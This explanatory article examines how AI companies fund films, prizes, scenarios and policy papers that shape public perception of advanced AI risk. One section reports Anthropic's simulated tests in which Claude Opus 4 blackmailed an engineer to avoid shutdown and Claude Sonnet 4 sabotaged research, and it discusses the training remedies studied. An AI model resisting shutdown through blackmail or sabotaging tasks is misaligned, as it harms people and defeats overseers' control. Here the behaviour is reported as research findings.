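# Industry-sponsored narratives and public perception of advanced AI risk

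## What is an industry-sponsored narrative about AI risk?

An industry-sponsored narrative is a story, scenario or recurring message about artificial intelligence that is paid for, wholly or partly, by firms or investors who profit from AI. It may be a feature film, a forecast of the year 2030, a television advert about a data centre or a series of interviews with researchers. Some of these narratives discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while others affect how people judge the dangers by leaving them out. Very few voters, journalists or legislators can test an AI system themselves, so most depend on other people's accounts of what it can do and what might go wrong, and the companies with the most to gain or lose produce many of those accounts.

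### The risk, and why experts disagree about it

Advanced AI risk means the possible large-scale harms of highly capable AI, including loss of human control, catastrophic misuse and severe economic disruption. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) surveys the evidence, drawing on more than 100 experts, under a mandate from the governments that attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley, England. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists the report's three categories of risk: malicious use, from crime to biological and chemical threats; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy.

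Loss of control means that an AI system operates beyond anyone's power to direct it. ASIS's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary for security professionals, reports that some experts call this implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and specialists in the field differ roughly tenfold in their estimates of existential risk.

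Part of the gap comes from the lack of past catastrophes to count, which leaves the estimates resting on arguments about systems that do not yet exist. Part may come from what the experts have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with core safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may raise concern, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them.

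A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be useful, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, added that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. When experts disagree this much about a high-stakes question, whoever tells the most persuasive story can have a lot of influence.

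### Agendas, frames and stories

A communicator can influence an audience without offering an opinion, by affecting which subjects the audience thinks about. Researchers call this agenda-setting. If every news bulletin for a month covers AI and jobs, viewers will probably rank jobs high among AI's problems, whatever conclusions the reporters draw.

Framing concerns how people understand a subject once they attend to it. To frame an issue is to select certain aspects of it in a way that suggests what the problem is and what should be done. In *Framing* (1993), the standard account, the communication scholar Robert Entman listed four things a communicator can do through a frame: define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. One text need not do all four.

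In an invented example, an AI company announces that its newest model took nine days to find 40 previously unknown flaws in software that runs municipal waterworks. The manufacturer has repaired 31 of them. The company wants to build a large data centre to train the model's successor, and a laboratory in a rival country expects to match the result within a year. Three editors could each write a different, accurate story from these facts.

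| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Old software is full of holes | Too few skilled engineers | The company did a public service | Use the model widely and approve the data centre |
| Danger | A similar model could help someone attack the water supply | A company built the capability before defences were ready | The company was reckless | Test and license such models before release |
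| Race | A rival state will soon have the same capability | Foreign laboratories are catching up | Delay is irresponsible | Build faster and relax the rules |

Without lying, the editors can strengthen the progress story by leaving out the nine flaws that remain open, or the danger story by leaving out the 31 repairs. In his account of framing, Entman stressed that what a text omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes, because people rarely supply the missing interpretation themselves.

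Framing can substantially change people's choices even when the facts are identical. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read the same options described by deaths, so that either 400 people would certainly die or there was a one-third chance that nobody would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs and some will resist. This warning applies to every case of sponsored messaging.

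A narrative adds people, events and an order in time to a frame. At a workshop that the US National Academies recorded in *Understanding Narratives for National Security* (2018), the literary scholar James Phelan described narrative as a way of organising experience and giving it meaning. The race frame fits into a headline, and it becomes a narrative when it gains a protagonist, a rival, a deadline and a picture of what happens to the loser. Such a story may change a person's belief without the person having weighed an argument for it, an effect psychologists call narrative persuasion. Yasmin Ibison of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, sees two plots in most media coverage, one in which AI saves the world and one in which AI ends it. In *AI and the power of narratives*, Ibison objects that both distract from the data AI systems depend on and from the harm they do to people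 and the environment.

Finally, sponsorship depends only on funding. A film counts as industry-sponsored if an AI company paid for part of it, even if the director had complete freedom. A novelist who reaches a company's preferred conclusion without industry funding has not produced a sponsored narrative. Some cases are hard to classify, such as funding from a charitable foundation whose endowment consists largely of shares in AI companies. The definition applies whether the message is true or false, cheerful or frightening, and whether or not the audience knows who paid.

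### What companies gain from public belief

The most obvious thing AI companies could gain from such a narrative is lighter regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts said the industry wants to maximise profit, keep the burden of rules low, look good, and have rules that do not change every few months. They also warned against treating the industry as a single actor, since firms want different and sometimes opposing policies.

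Public opinion also matters to companies locally, because data centres need land, power and the consent of the places that host them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, point to a multimillion-dollar campaign in which Meta, the owner of Facebook, presented data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico. People who see such adverts can object to a data centre at a planning meeting. Customers are also more likely to hand over sensitive work if they believe a system is safe. A talented researcher may choose an employer whose mission sounds important, and an investor who expects AI to transform the economy will pay more for a share in the company.

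Optimism straightforwardly serves most of these interests. If the technology is beneficial and its makers have its dangers under control, there is little need for new rules and good reason to buy it.

Alarm about AI can also help large companies if it leads to safety rules, because they can spread the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman has made this point about American drug approval, where established firms handle the expense of proving safety far better than small innovators do, and about the banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson extends the argument to AI, describing a recurring sequence from the printing press onward in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then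 legislation that entrenches the leading firms. A frightening account of AI may also advertise its power, and fear of a foreign rival can support requests for public money and quick permits.

Dickinson's history is limited as evidence about motive because it concerns what happens after people become afraid, and large firms could profit from a fear they did nothing to create. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the opposite worry, that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Accusing others of self-serving warnings can also be self-serving, since a company that dislikes a safety rule has good reason to describe it as helping its larger competitors. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

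A message's tone therefore reveals little about its motive. An executive may also sincerely believe a claim that happens to raise the share price.

### From influence to capture

A classic source for the suspicion that companies welcome rules for their own benefit is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He named four things that an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products (or help for complementary ones) and fixed prices.

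The part of Stigler's theory most relevant to AI is his explanation of why companies often prefer rules to cash. A subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains among existing firms. His evidence came from mid-century American industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler thought voters tolerate such arrangements because they cannot vote on each issue separately and must leave wide discretion to representatives. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and for limits on what an industry can get. For instance, small firms have more influence in politics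 than in the market.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The term now covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. Later writers attached it to his idea. Wei and colleagues use the term only when industry influence has produced a policy outcome against the public interest. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, whose definition is discussed in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also require that the industry intended the result and that the diversion from the public interest is consistent or repeated.

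On either definition, a critic who alleges capture must show both that a company got its way and that the public lost as a result. Showing that the public lost requires a view of what the public interest is, which is hard to settle for AI, since the experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 different goals for regulation. Most of them did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured then, though many disliked the amount of industry influence.

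Epistemic capture occurs earlier, by shaping what people know. Birhane and colleagues use the term for industry influence over media, public debate, and the production of knowledge, the last through research funding and university partnerships. They cite an analysis of 1,000 news articles on AI in which corporate speakers were by far the most quoted and no civil society speaker was among the top 25. The count shows that readers most often see companies' descriptions of AI, but it does not establish capture on its own, because companies are also responsible for much of the news that reporters cover.

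*Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023), an ethnographic study of digital trade agreements, traces how such descriptions can reach the law. In its account, lobbyists began with ideas that trade officials already held and extended them into new frames. The officials adopted these frames as the public interest and wrote them into research and law. The result looked like consensus, and people stopped considering alternatives without anyone having to defeat them.

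Narrative capture occurs when an interested sponsor's account becomes the default and its audience cannot readily see or correct the sponsor's influence. Other writers use the phrase more broadly. The AI Accountability Lab's web summary, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, applies it to messages such as "regulation stifles innovation". A signed newspaper column from a trade association could count under that usage, but not under the narrower definition, because readers know who is speaking and can look for a reply. Deciding when an account has become the default requires more detailed criteria.

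Industry-sponsored narratives differ from ordinary advertising and lobbying. A company advertises a chatbot to win customers, who can see the brand and try the product. A lobbyist asks an official for a particular decision, often under disclosure rules. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation in policymaking as inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about their systems that regulators need to learn. Advertising and lobbying can each contribute to capture, but they amount to it only with the further effects on policy, knowledge or public debate.

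### A claim's origin and its truth

Sponsorship is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Rejecting a claim only because of its source is an error that logicians call the genetic fallacy.

A company's strong motive to make a claim regardless of the facts pushes the claim's value as evidence towards zero, but does not turn it into evidence for the opposite. Suppose a reader thinks a safety claim is as likely to be true as false, and then a company publishes a film asserting it. If the company would have made the film with 90 percent probability whether or not the claim was true, the film carries no information and the reader should stay at 50 percent. If the probability was 90 percent for a true claim and 60 percent for a false one, the film favours the claim by 1.5 to 1, and the reader should move to 60 percent.

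An AI company may profit as much from a warning as from a reassurance. The 
common rule of giving extra credit to statements against the speaker's interest, as when a manufacturer admits a defect, therefore works poorly for AI. Independent support is a better guide. A company that says advanced AI could cause a catastrophe profits from some of the consequences of being believed, but the UN panel also declined to rule such harm out. The panel's position gives readers a reason to take the possibility seriously without relying on the company's word.

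Readers can make these adjustments only if they know who paid. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a political article about AI and finds that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Those ties do not refute the article's argument, but readers needed to know about them to decide how closely to check it.

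## Which stories and films have technology firms paid for?

Intel, the chipmaker, was publishing science fiction more than a decade before Google commissioned its first film about AI, and it also used fiction to design products. Brian David Johnson, Intel's official futurist, wrote stories about people living with devices that did not yet exist. He told Scientific American, in *Intel Futurist on Why We Should Not Fear the Future*, that these stories often became part of the final product specification. He said they let him explore the human and ethical effects of a technology in advance, and that engineers love science fiction.

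Intel's anthologies belonged to the Tomorrow Project, a programme it started around 2011 to get the public talking about where computing was going. The company intended all the stories to convey that humanity still controls its own destiny. Johnson presented this message as a call to take part, arguing that people make the future by what they do and so should discuss it with their families and governments. Few readers at the time would have connected the message with AI safety, but a story about people permanently losing control of a machine would have worked against the anthologies' purpose.

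Microsoft gave its authors more freedom in *Future Visions* (2015), a free 239-page anthology. Eight novelists, including Ann Leckie and David Brin, and the graphic novelist Blue Delliquanti visited the company's research laboratories, chose which areas to explore and questioned the scientists. According to Microsoft's *‘Future Visions’ anthology brings together science fiction*, nobody asked them to write about a particular technology. Leckie, whose story is about a far-future dispute that depends on machine translation, said technology that doesn't do what people expect is a good source of conflict.

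Although no one dictated a plot, Microsoft still influenced the subjects by choosing what to show the writers, which is a form of agenda-setting. Allison Linn, one of the two Microsoft employees who edited the book, recalled that the company was then very interested in machine learning and its Skype Translator, and that many of the writers took up the same subjects. Readers could at least allow for this influence, because the subtitle names Microsoft.

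Commissioned science fiction has since become a small profession. *The Applied Sci-Fi Project*, from ASU's Center for Science and the Imagination, describes consultants who pair novelists with corporate and government clients, think tanks that order stories about policy problems, and venture firms that search the latest novels for product ideas.

### Google's films

Google's programme, by contrast, aimed to change how AI appears on screen. In April 2025 the company announced AI on Screen, an 18-month scheme with Range Media Partners, a Hollywood talent management and production company, to commission short films about people and AI. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* invited filmmakers to send Range ideas in any genre, including thrillers, and asked for stories about the emotional and ethical dilemmas of life with intelligent machines. The partners hoped to expand some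 of the shorts into features. A Los Angeles Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Tries Funding Short Films Showing 'Less Nightmarish' Visions of AI*, adds that the films run for 15 to 20 minutes and do not promote Google's products or use AI in their production.

In the announcement, Google spoke of discussion and diverse viewpoints and did not mention AI's reputation, but the motive is clearer in other sources. Newcombe's *Google Is Getting Into the Movie Business to Produce Pro-Tech Propaganda* quotes a LinkedIn description saying that Mira Lane, the Google executive who presented the programme to the press, works on how the company can "combat a deluge of dystopian narratives". The Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) describes the shorts as part of an effort to help AI overcome a "massive public relations problem". That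 problem could become expensive, since a jury that distrusts AI may be less sympathetic to an AI company in court.

Michael Keaton directed and starred in the first film, *Sweetwater*, from a script by his son, Sean Douglas. Keaton plays Robert Rogers, who returns to his childhood home on the eve of its sale. The house has become a museum to his late mother, a celebrity, and an obsessed fan has built a holographic AI version of her that shows Rogers around. The hologram glitches and has no information about what mother and son did off camera. Google's AI researchers advised on how such a hologram could plausibly work, according to Brooks Barnes's Infobae article *Google ingresa en Hollywood con una misión* (2026).

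In *Sweetwater*, which is gentler than most films about AI, a son has to decide what he thinks of a copy that a stranger has made of his dead mother. Google said in *AI on Screen premiere* that it hoped to start conversations about "generative ghosts", digital versions of dead relatives. The ethical question the film raises about AI concerns a family's grief and has little to do with loss of control, catastrophic misuse or mass unemployment.

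The second film, *Lucid*, by Sammi Cohen, follows a couple who risk everything on a dream-sharing device to escape their suffocating lives. One Slashdot commenter noted that Google had picked one film about a simulated dead parent and another about using technology to escape misery, and asked whether the filmmakers were trolling the company.

More people have probably read about Google's two films, *Sweetwater* and *Lucid*, than have seen them. Google expected to release both in 2025. *Sweetwater* premiered in New York and then had a few December screenings for likely Academy Award voters, who left it off their shortlist. Book and Film Globe's *Google's AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place* reported that it had no streaming release planned as of January 2026. It has since played at festivals. *Lucid* was "coming soon" when *Sweetwater* premiered and appears not to have been released.

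AI on Screen is now part of 100 Zeros, a wider film and television venture between Google and Range. According to Infobae, the venture aims to influence how technology, especially Google's, appears on screen, try out new forms of entertainment, and build relationships with talent. 100 Zeros is due to release microdramas, which are serials in short episodes for phones, from December 2026. One is *Dateable*, a 30-part reality show in which a woman films herself on an Android phone as she tries to find love before turning 30. The earlier shorts had avoided such product placement. Jonathan Zepp, who runs entertainment content at Google, told Barnes that screen portrayals of technology are often a little misinformed and that society benefits from accurate ones.

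Before any of this, in 2024, 100 Zeros contributed marketing money to *Cuckoo*, an independent horror film, and its logo appeared in the opening credits. Newcombe and SiliconANGLE (2025) both report that Google sought no publicity. The press did not cover 100 Zeros until the following May, so a viewer who noticed the logo had little chance of connecting it with Google. Nothing suggests that the money changed the film, but the case shows that a sponsor can appear in a film's credits without telling the audience who it is.

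Google also sells tools for making films, which is a separate business. The Week's *Google* (2026) covers a $75 million research partnership between Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and the studio A24 to develop such tools, as well as *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated film made with Google's AI. A film can be made with AI without containing any message about AI. Google describes the AI on Screen shorts as the reverse, "about AI, not made with AI", in *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*.

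A company that owns a studio can also influence the stories people see by not releasing a film. Infobae reports that Amazon MGM Studios decided in 2026 not to release *Artificial*, a scathing dramatisation of OpenAI, and that Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI. The investment gives Amazon an obvious motive, but it does not prove why the studio dropped the film, since studios drop films for many reasons.

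### A prize for hopeful futures

In March 2026 Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the prize-contest foundation XPRIZE, launched the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction. Under the terms in XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, anyone could submit a three-minute film or trailer with a written treatment, using live action, animation or AI. Entries had to depict "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". In its own call for entries, Google asked for a future that was "optimistic" and "technology-forward".

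The winner would receive $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million to turn the idea into a feature film. Four runners-up would get $100,000 each, and the organisers later added $10,000 for each of the top ten. These awards total $3.1 million, and early publicity had promised further prizes to make up the difference.

Google and Range backed the competition through 100 Zeros and agreed to help produce the winning feature. The sponsors were the business software company Salesforce, the investment firm ARK Invest and the video game business Xsolla. Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, a page from the event's organisers, also lists individual backers, including Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. The amount each paid is not public. Several have large interests in AI, so the prize fits the definition of an industry-sponsored narrative even though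 a non-profit foundation ran it.

XPRIZE (2026) named four judges in August: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Google's Mira Lane, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. Half the panel had ties to the prize's supporters, Lane through Google and Roddenberry because he had helped to fund the prize. Diamandis hosted the final but did not judge.

An unnamed partner company checked the more than 2,500 entries against the guidelines, and most of the selection happened at this stage, before the panel saw anything. After complaints about the judging and the content of some videos, XPRIZE said that it had not been directly involved in judging so far and would take an active role in the final phases. It also took videos it considered inconsistent with its values off its YouTube playlist. XPRIZE acknowledged that some content was hard to watch, so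 the removals may have had nothing to do with opinions about AI.

*The Gifted*, by an independent filmmaker who works as Jeff Synthesized, won the Future Vision XPRIZE. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, tells of a boy of 11 whose mother has died. Using "love and code", he builds an imitation of how she spoke and what she was like. Something then emerges across the town's computer networks and quietly cares for the whole community.

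This plot is reassuring about a central risk, loss of control. A child working alone builds a system that spreads through a town's networks and acts on residents who may not know it exists. It turns out well, apparently because the boy made the system with love. But a developer's good intentions do not guarantee a safe system, and nobody in the outline seems able to inspect this one or switch it off. The feature could still address these questions, since a three-minute trailer has little room for them.

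### Who had control

The sponsors of these programmes mostly put their names to them. Much less is public about who could change or reject a story.

| Programme | Who chose the theme | Who approved the work | Who owns it | Did the audience know the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's anthologies | Intel set the overall message | Unknown | Intel published the books; authors' rights unknown | Yes |
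| *Future Visions* | Authors, from the research Microsoft showed them | Two Microsoft employees edited it; final say unknown | Microsoft released the book; authors' rights unknown | Yes, from the subtitle |
| AI on Screen | Google and Range set the subject; filmmakers proposed stories | Google and Range commissioned the films; final say over scripts unknown | Unknown | Yes, from Google's publicity |
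| *Cuckoo* | No known role for Google | No known role for Google | Unknown | Only as "100 Zeros" |
| Future Vision XPRIZE | Organisers required hope; entrants chose stories | A partner screened entries and a panel judged; final say over the feature unknown | Not in the announcements, which refer entrants to the full rules | Yes |

The gap matters most for AI on Screen. If Google could demand a new ending, *Sweetwater* is closer to corporate communication than if Keaton and Douglas had the final say. Range, the intermediary, also had its own interests. It represents both Douglas and Cohen, its production arm develops the films, and it has a continuing partnership with Google to protect. A filmmaker in that position may anticipate what the sponsor would like without being told.

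### The argument over optimism

Diamandis justifies the prize by arguing that people need something to look forward to. "I challenge you to talk about one positive movie about technology," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, adding that nobody would want to live in the only future they had been shown. The organisers also argue that inventions often appear in stories before anyone builds them, as the submarine and the video call did. On this view, a culture that imagines only ruin will produce fewer good inventions. Johnson's experience gave this some support, since roboticists kept telling him they had entered the field because of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*.

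It is easy to name films that meet Diamandis's challenge. Slashdot's commenters named *Wall-E*, *Interstellar* and *Short Circuit*, all with likeable machines, and his own favourite example, *Star Trek*, has been popular for decades. A weaker claim, that recent films and series about AI are mostly dark, is more plausible. Infobae cites four from 2026 that portray technology and the people behind it as venal, reckless or dangerous. But four titles don't show what most films and series are like, and drama needs something to go wrong. The share of films in which AI turns on people reflects what sells tickets, so it isn't evidence that this is likely or unlikely to happen.

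Hollywood also has a stake in how AI is portrayed. Wong and Lee (2025) report in *Google-backed film presents a softer AI* that people in the industry fear AI will infringe their copyrights and compete with them for work. A sponsor can reasonably say that it is adding a missing view, since frightening stories sell and filmmakers have their own grievance against AI.

Critics call the results propaganda. Newcombe used the word in her headline, and William Schwartz, reviewing *Sweetwater* for Book and Film Globe, called it "AI agitprop", though he also found that the AI was mostly a convenient device for a sentimental family story. A better objection is that the competition's terms exclude certain stories. The requirement of hope allows a story in which people notice a threat and overcome it, but not one in which they notice too late. Google's phrase "technology-forward" is narrower still. A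 film about a society that flourishes after deciding not to build a dangerous system would be hopeful, but it seems unlikely to fit that description.

This objection applies less to AI on Screen, because entrants were asked for ethical dilemmas and thrillers. But Google chose which proposals to fund, and two films are too few to reveal a pattern.

### Does dark fiction make AI behave badly?

A newer argument for optimistic stories is that they could influence AI systems themselves. Language models learn from a large amount of text, including fiction, before a company trains them to act as helpful assistants. If that text is full of treacherous machines, a model might learn that AIs behave treacherously.

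In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces where, for example, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* stresses that these were controlled simulations and that the company had seen no such behaviour in real use.

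In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude why*, on what caused the behaviour and how to correct it, with a longer technical account of the same title by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). The team concluded that the behaviour came mainly from the first stage of training and that later safety training had failed to suppress it. That safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. The researchers believe that in unfamiliar situations the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave.

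They tested this by adding better stories. A language model wrote fiction about AI characters who followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail and did not resemble the tests. The Next Web (2026) instead describes characters in the same kinds of scenarios as the tests, which would have made the result less surprising. Training on these stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

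Anthropic measured a benefit from good fiction but only inferred the harm from dark fiction. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Every story experiment started with a model that had already been trained on its original text, so none could show how it would have behaved without the dark stories. Good stories could improve a model's behavior whatever had caused the problem. The training text also included news reports, safety research and forum arguments about dangerous AI, as well as thrillers in which humans commit blackmail, and any of these could have contributed.

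Another experiment is consistent with the science fiction explanation. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name, but not which texts the model learned the worse underlying behaviour from.

Fiction was one of several remedies, and not clearly the best. The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as some 85 million tokens of scenarios designed to resemble the tests, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored zero on the blackmail test, but a combination of methods produced this result, and Anthropic trained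 Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in the test.

None of this is a strong reason to pay for hopeful films. Diamandis announced his prize two months before Anthropic published the finding, and he argued for it then in terms of human viewers. Even if dark fiction does teach models bad habits, a film reaches a language model mainly as text, through its script, subtitles and reviews. The 12,000 stories came to about 30 million tokens, very roughly the length of a thousand feature screenplays, while the XPRIZE will pay $2.5 million towards a single film. A developer worried about what its models have read can generate corrective stories by machine, as Anthropic did, and add them to the training data without showing them to a human audience.

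## Are company foresight programmes forecasts or advocacy?

AI companies also describe the future in policy papers, economic models and scenarios. Officials are more likely to rely on these than on a short film, because economists and policy staff write them and they look like research. A company's foresight programme is its organised work on possible futures. It can include both forecasting, which predicts what will probably happen and can turn out wrong, and advocacy, which recommends what governments or the public should do. A programme can do both openly, but readers may trust a recommendation as they would a forecast.

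### How planners build scenarios

A scenario describes one way the future could turn out, without saying that it will. Planners start with a decision and choose the uncertainties that matter most to it. They combine the possible outcomes into several futures, work out how each would unfold, and then ask what they should do now. A measure that helps in every future is an easy choice, while planners can hold off on a measure that helps in only one until they see signs of that future.

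The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s, its managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team, recalled in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that the team called this the "three-miracle" scenario and showed managers how much luck it would require. Companies would have to find and develop new fields very quickly, producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and nothing could interrupt the supply. In October 1973, war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

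Those scenarios were useful because they challenged what managers wanted to believe, although Wack admitted that many managers found the early ones interesting and carried on as before. The historian Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) that the scenarios also helped Shell defend the role of multinational oil companies against political attack. Shell's later public scenarios fit her account better. Its 2018 scenario, *Sky*, showed the world meeting the Paris climate goals while still burning oil and gas after 2050. Robert Brecha and colleagues calculated in *Nature Communications* in 2022 that warming under *Sky* would go well past 1.5 degrees, the more ambitious of those goals.

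One company used scenarios both to test its own assumptions and to present its business in a good light. Managers who relied on a flawed internal scenario could lose the company money, so its planners had a reason to include unpleasant futures. That reason does not apply to scenarios written for the public.

### Misleading by omission

In a hypothetical example, an AI company's planners choose two uncertainties, the speed of AI progress and the strength of the safeguards. They combine these into four futures and privately estimate how likely each is.

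| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Rapid growth and medical advances, with many people changing jobs (25%) | A company loses control of a system before anyone can respond (25%) |
| **Slow progress** | Gradual gains, with time for laws to adapt (35%) | Repeated accidents and misuse, with time to repair some of the damage (15%) |

The company publishes only the two futures with strong safeguards. Every sentence in its report could be accurate, including a note that the scenarios are not predictions. Readers would still conclude that the main open question is how fast AI will improve, and they would not learn that the planners put the chance of weak safeguards at 40 percent.

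The omission also changes what seems sensible to do. Retraining workers helps in both published futures, while the power to shut down a dangerous system matters most in the two the company left out. Because the report gives no probabilities, readers don't see that those of the published futures add up to only 60 percent. A safety group could mislead people in the same way by publishing only the futures with weak safeguards.

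### OpenAI's new social contract

In April 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a 13-page paper of policy proposals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the proposals and places them in a democratic tradition of "reimagining the social contract" after technological upheaval. A national investment fund would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth. Taxes would fall more heavily on capital, and workers would get shorter hours or better benefits as AI raised productivity. The proposals also include safety measures, such as audits of the most capable models and plans for containing a system that escapes control.

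The paper that OpenAI introduces on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) assumes that superintelligence, AI that outperforms the smartest humans, is coming. The page begins "As we move toward superintelligence", and none of the paper's 20 ideas is to slow the development of superintelligence. An official who treated those ideas as the full range of options would be choosing only how to adapt.

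OpenAI says its policy and research teams developed the ideas together, but *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the paper to the global affairs team, which handles the company's dealings with governments. The company invited readers to challenge the proposals and received more than 400 responses before it closed the inbox in June. It also offered grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits to use its models, for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", wording that favours applicants who accept the premise.

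Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* acknowledges OpenAI's self-interest but finds its paper more visionary than anything governments have produced. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats it as advertising. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, told Goldman that nine Senate sessions on AI in 2023 and 2024 had already discussed the same ideas, and that the hard part was building mechanisms to carry them out.

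The company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than the paper's tone. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised the proposals for audits and incident reports. But he pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates). The super PAC had campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* firmly supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists, but says only that policymakers should "begin considering" containment plans and incident reporting.

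The paper is therefore advocacy, and OpenAI signed it, so readers can allow for the company's interest. Google was equally open in its *AI Opportunity Agenda* (2023), which urged governments to invest in AI infrastructure, train workers and encourage adoption. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute does something closer to measurement, estimating how many people in each country use AI. But ranking countries by AI use makes low use look like a problem, and Microsoft sells AI products that would increase it.

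### Anthropic's three economies

Anthropic has published something closer to a forecast. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, released a model of the American economy up to 2030. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads the Institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in detail.

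The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI might take over updating a nurse's charts, for example, while she still draws blood. Users choose how many tasks AI can do, how widely people adopt it, how much more productive it makes them, how often it replaces workers rather than helping them, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment from these choices. Korinek and colleagues highlight three sets of assumptions.

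| Scenario | Comparison | GDP in 2030, against no AI | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Similar to the internet | 1.6% higher | 59.4% |
| Substantial | Bigger than the internet or the railways | 8.3% higher | 56.1% |
| Extreme | No precedent | 32.4% higher | 45.2% |

The extreme scenario would be poor marketing for AI. Nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, and those still in work earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, although wages in other occupations rise sharply. The economy produces about $44.4 trillion a year, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. Workers receive about $20 trillion in either case, which is 45 percent of the larger sum and 60 percent of the smaller one. Almost all of the extra $11 trillion a year goes to the owners of capital, who include Anthropic's shareholders.

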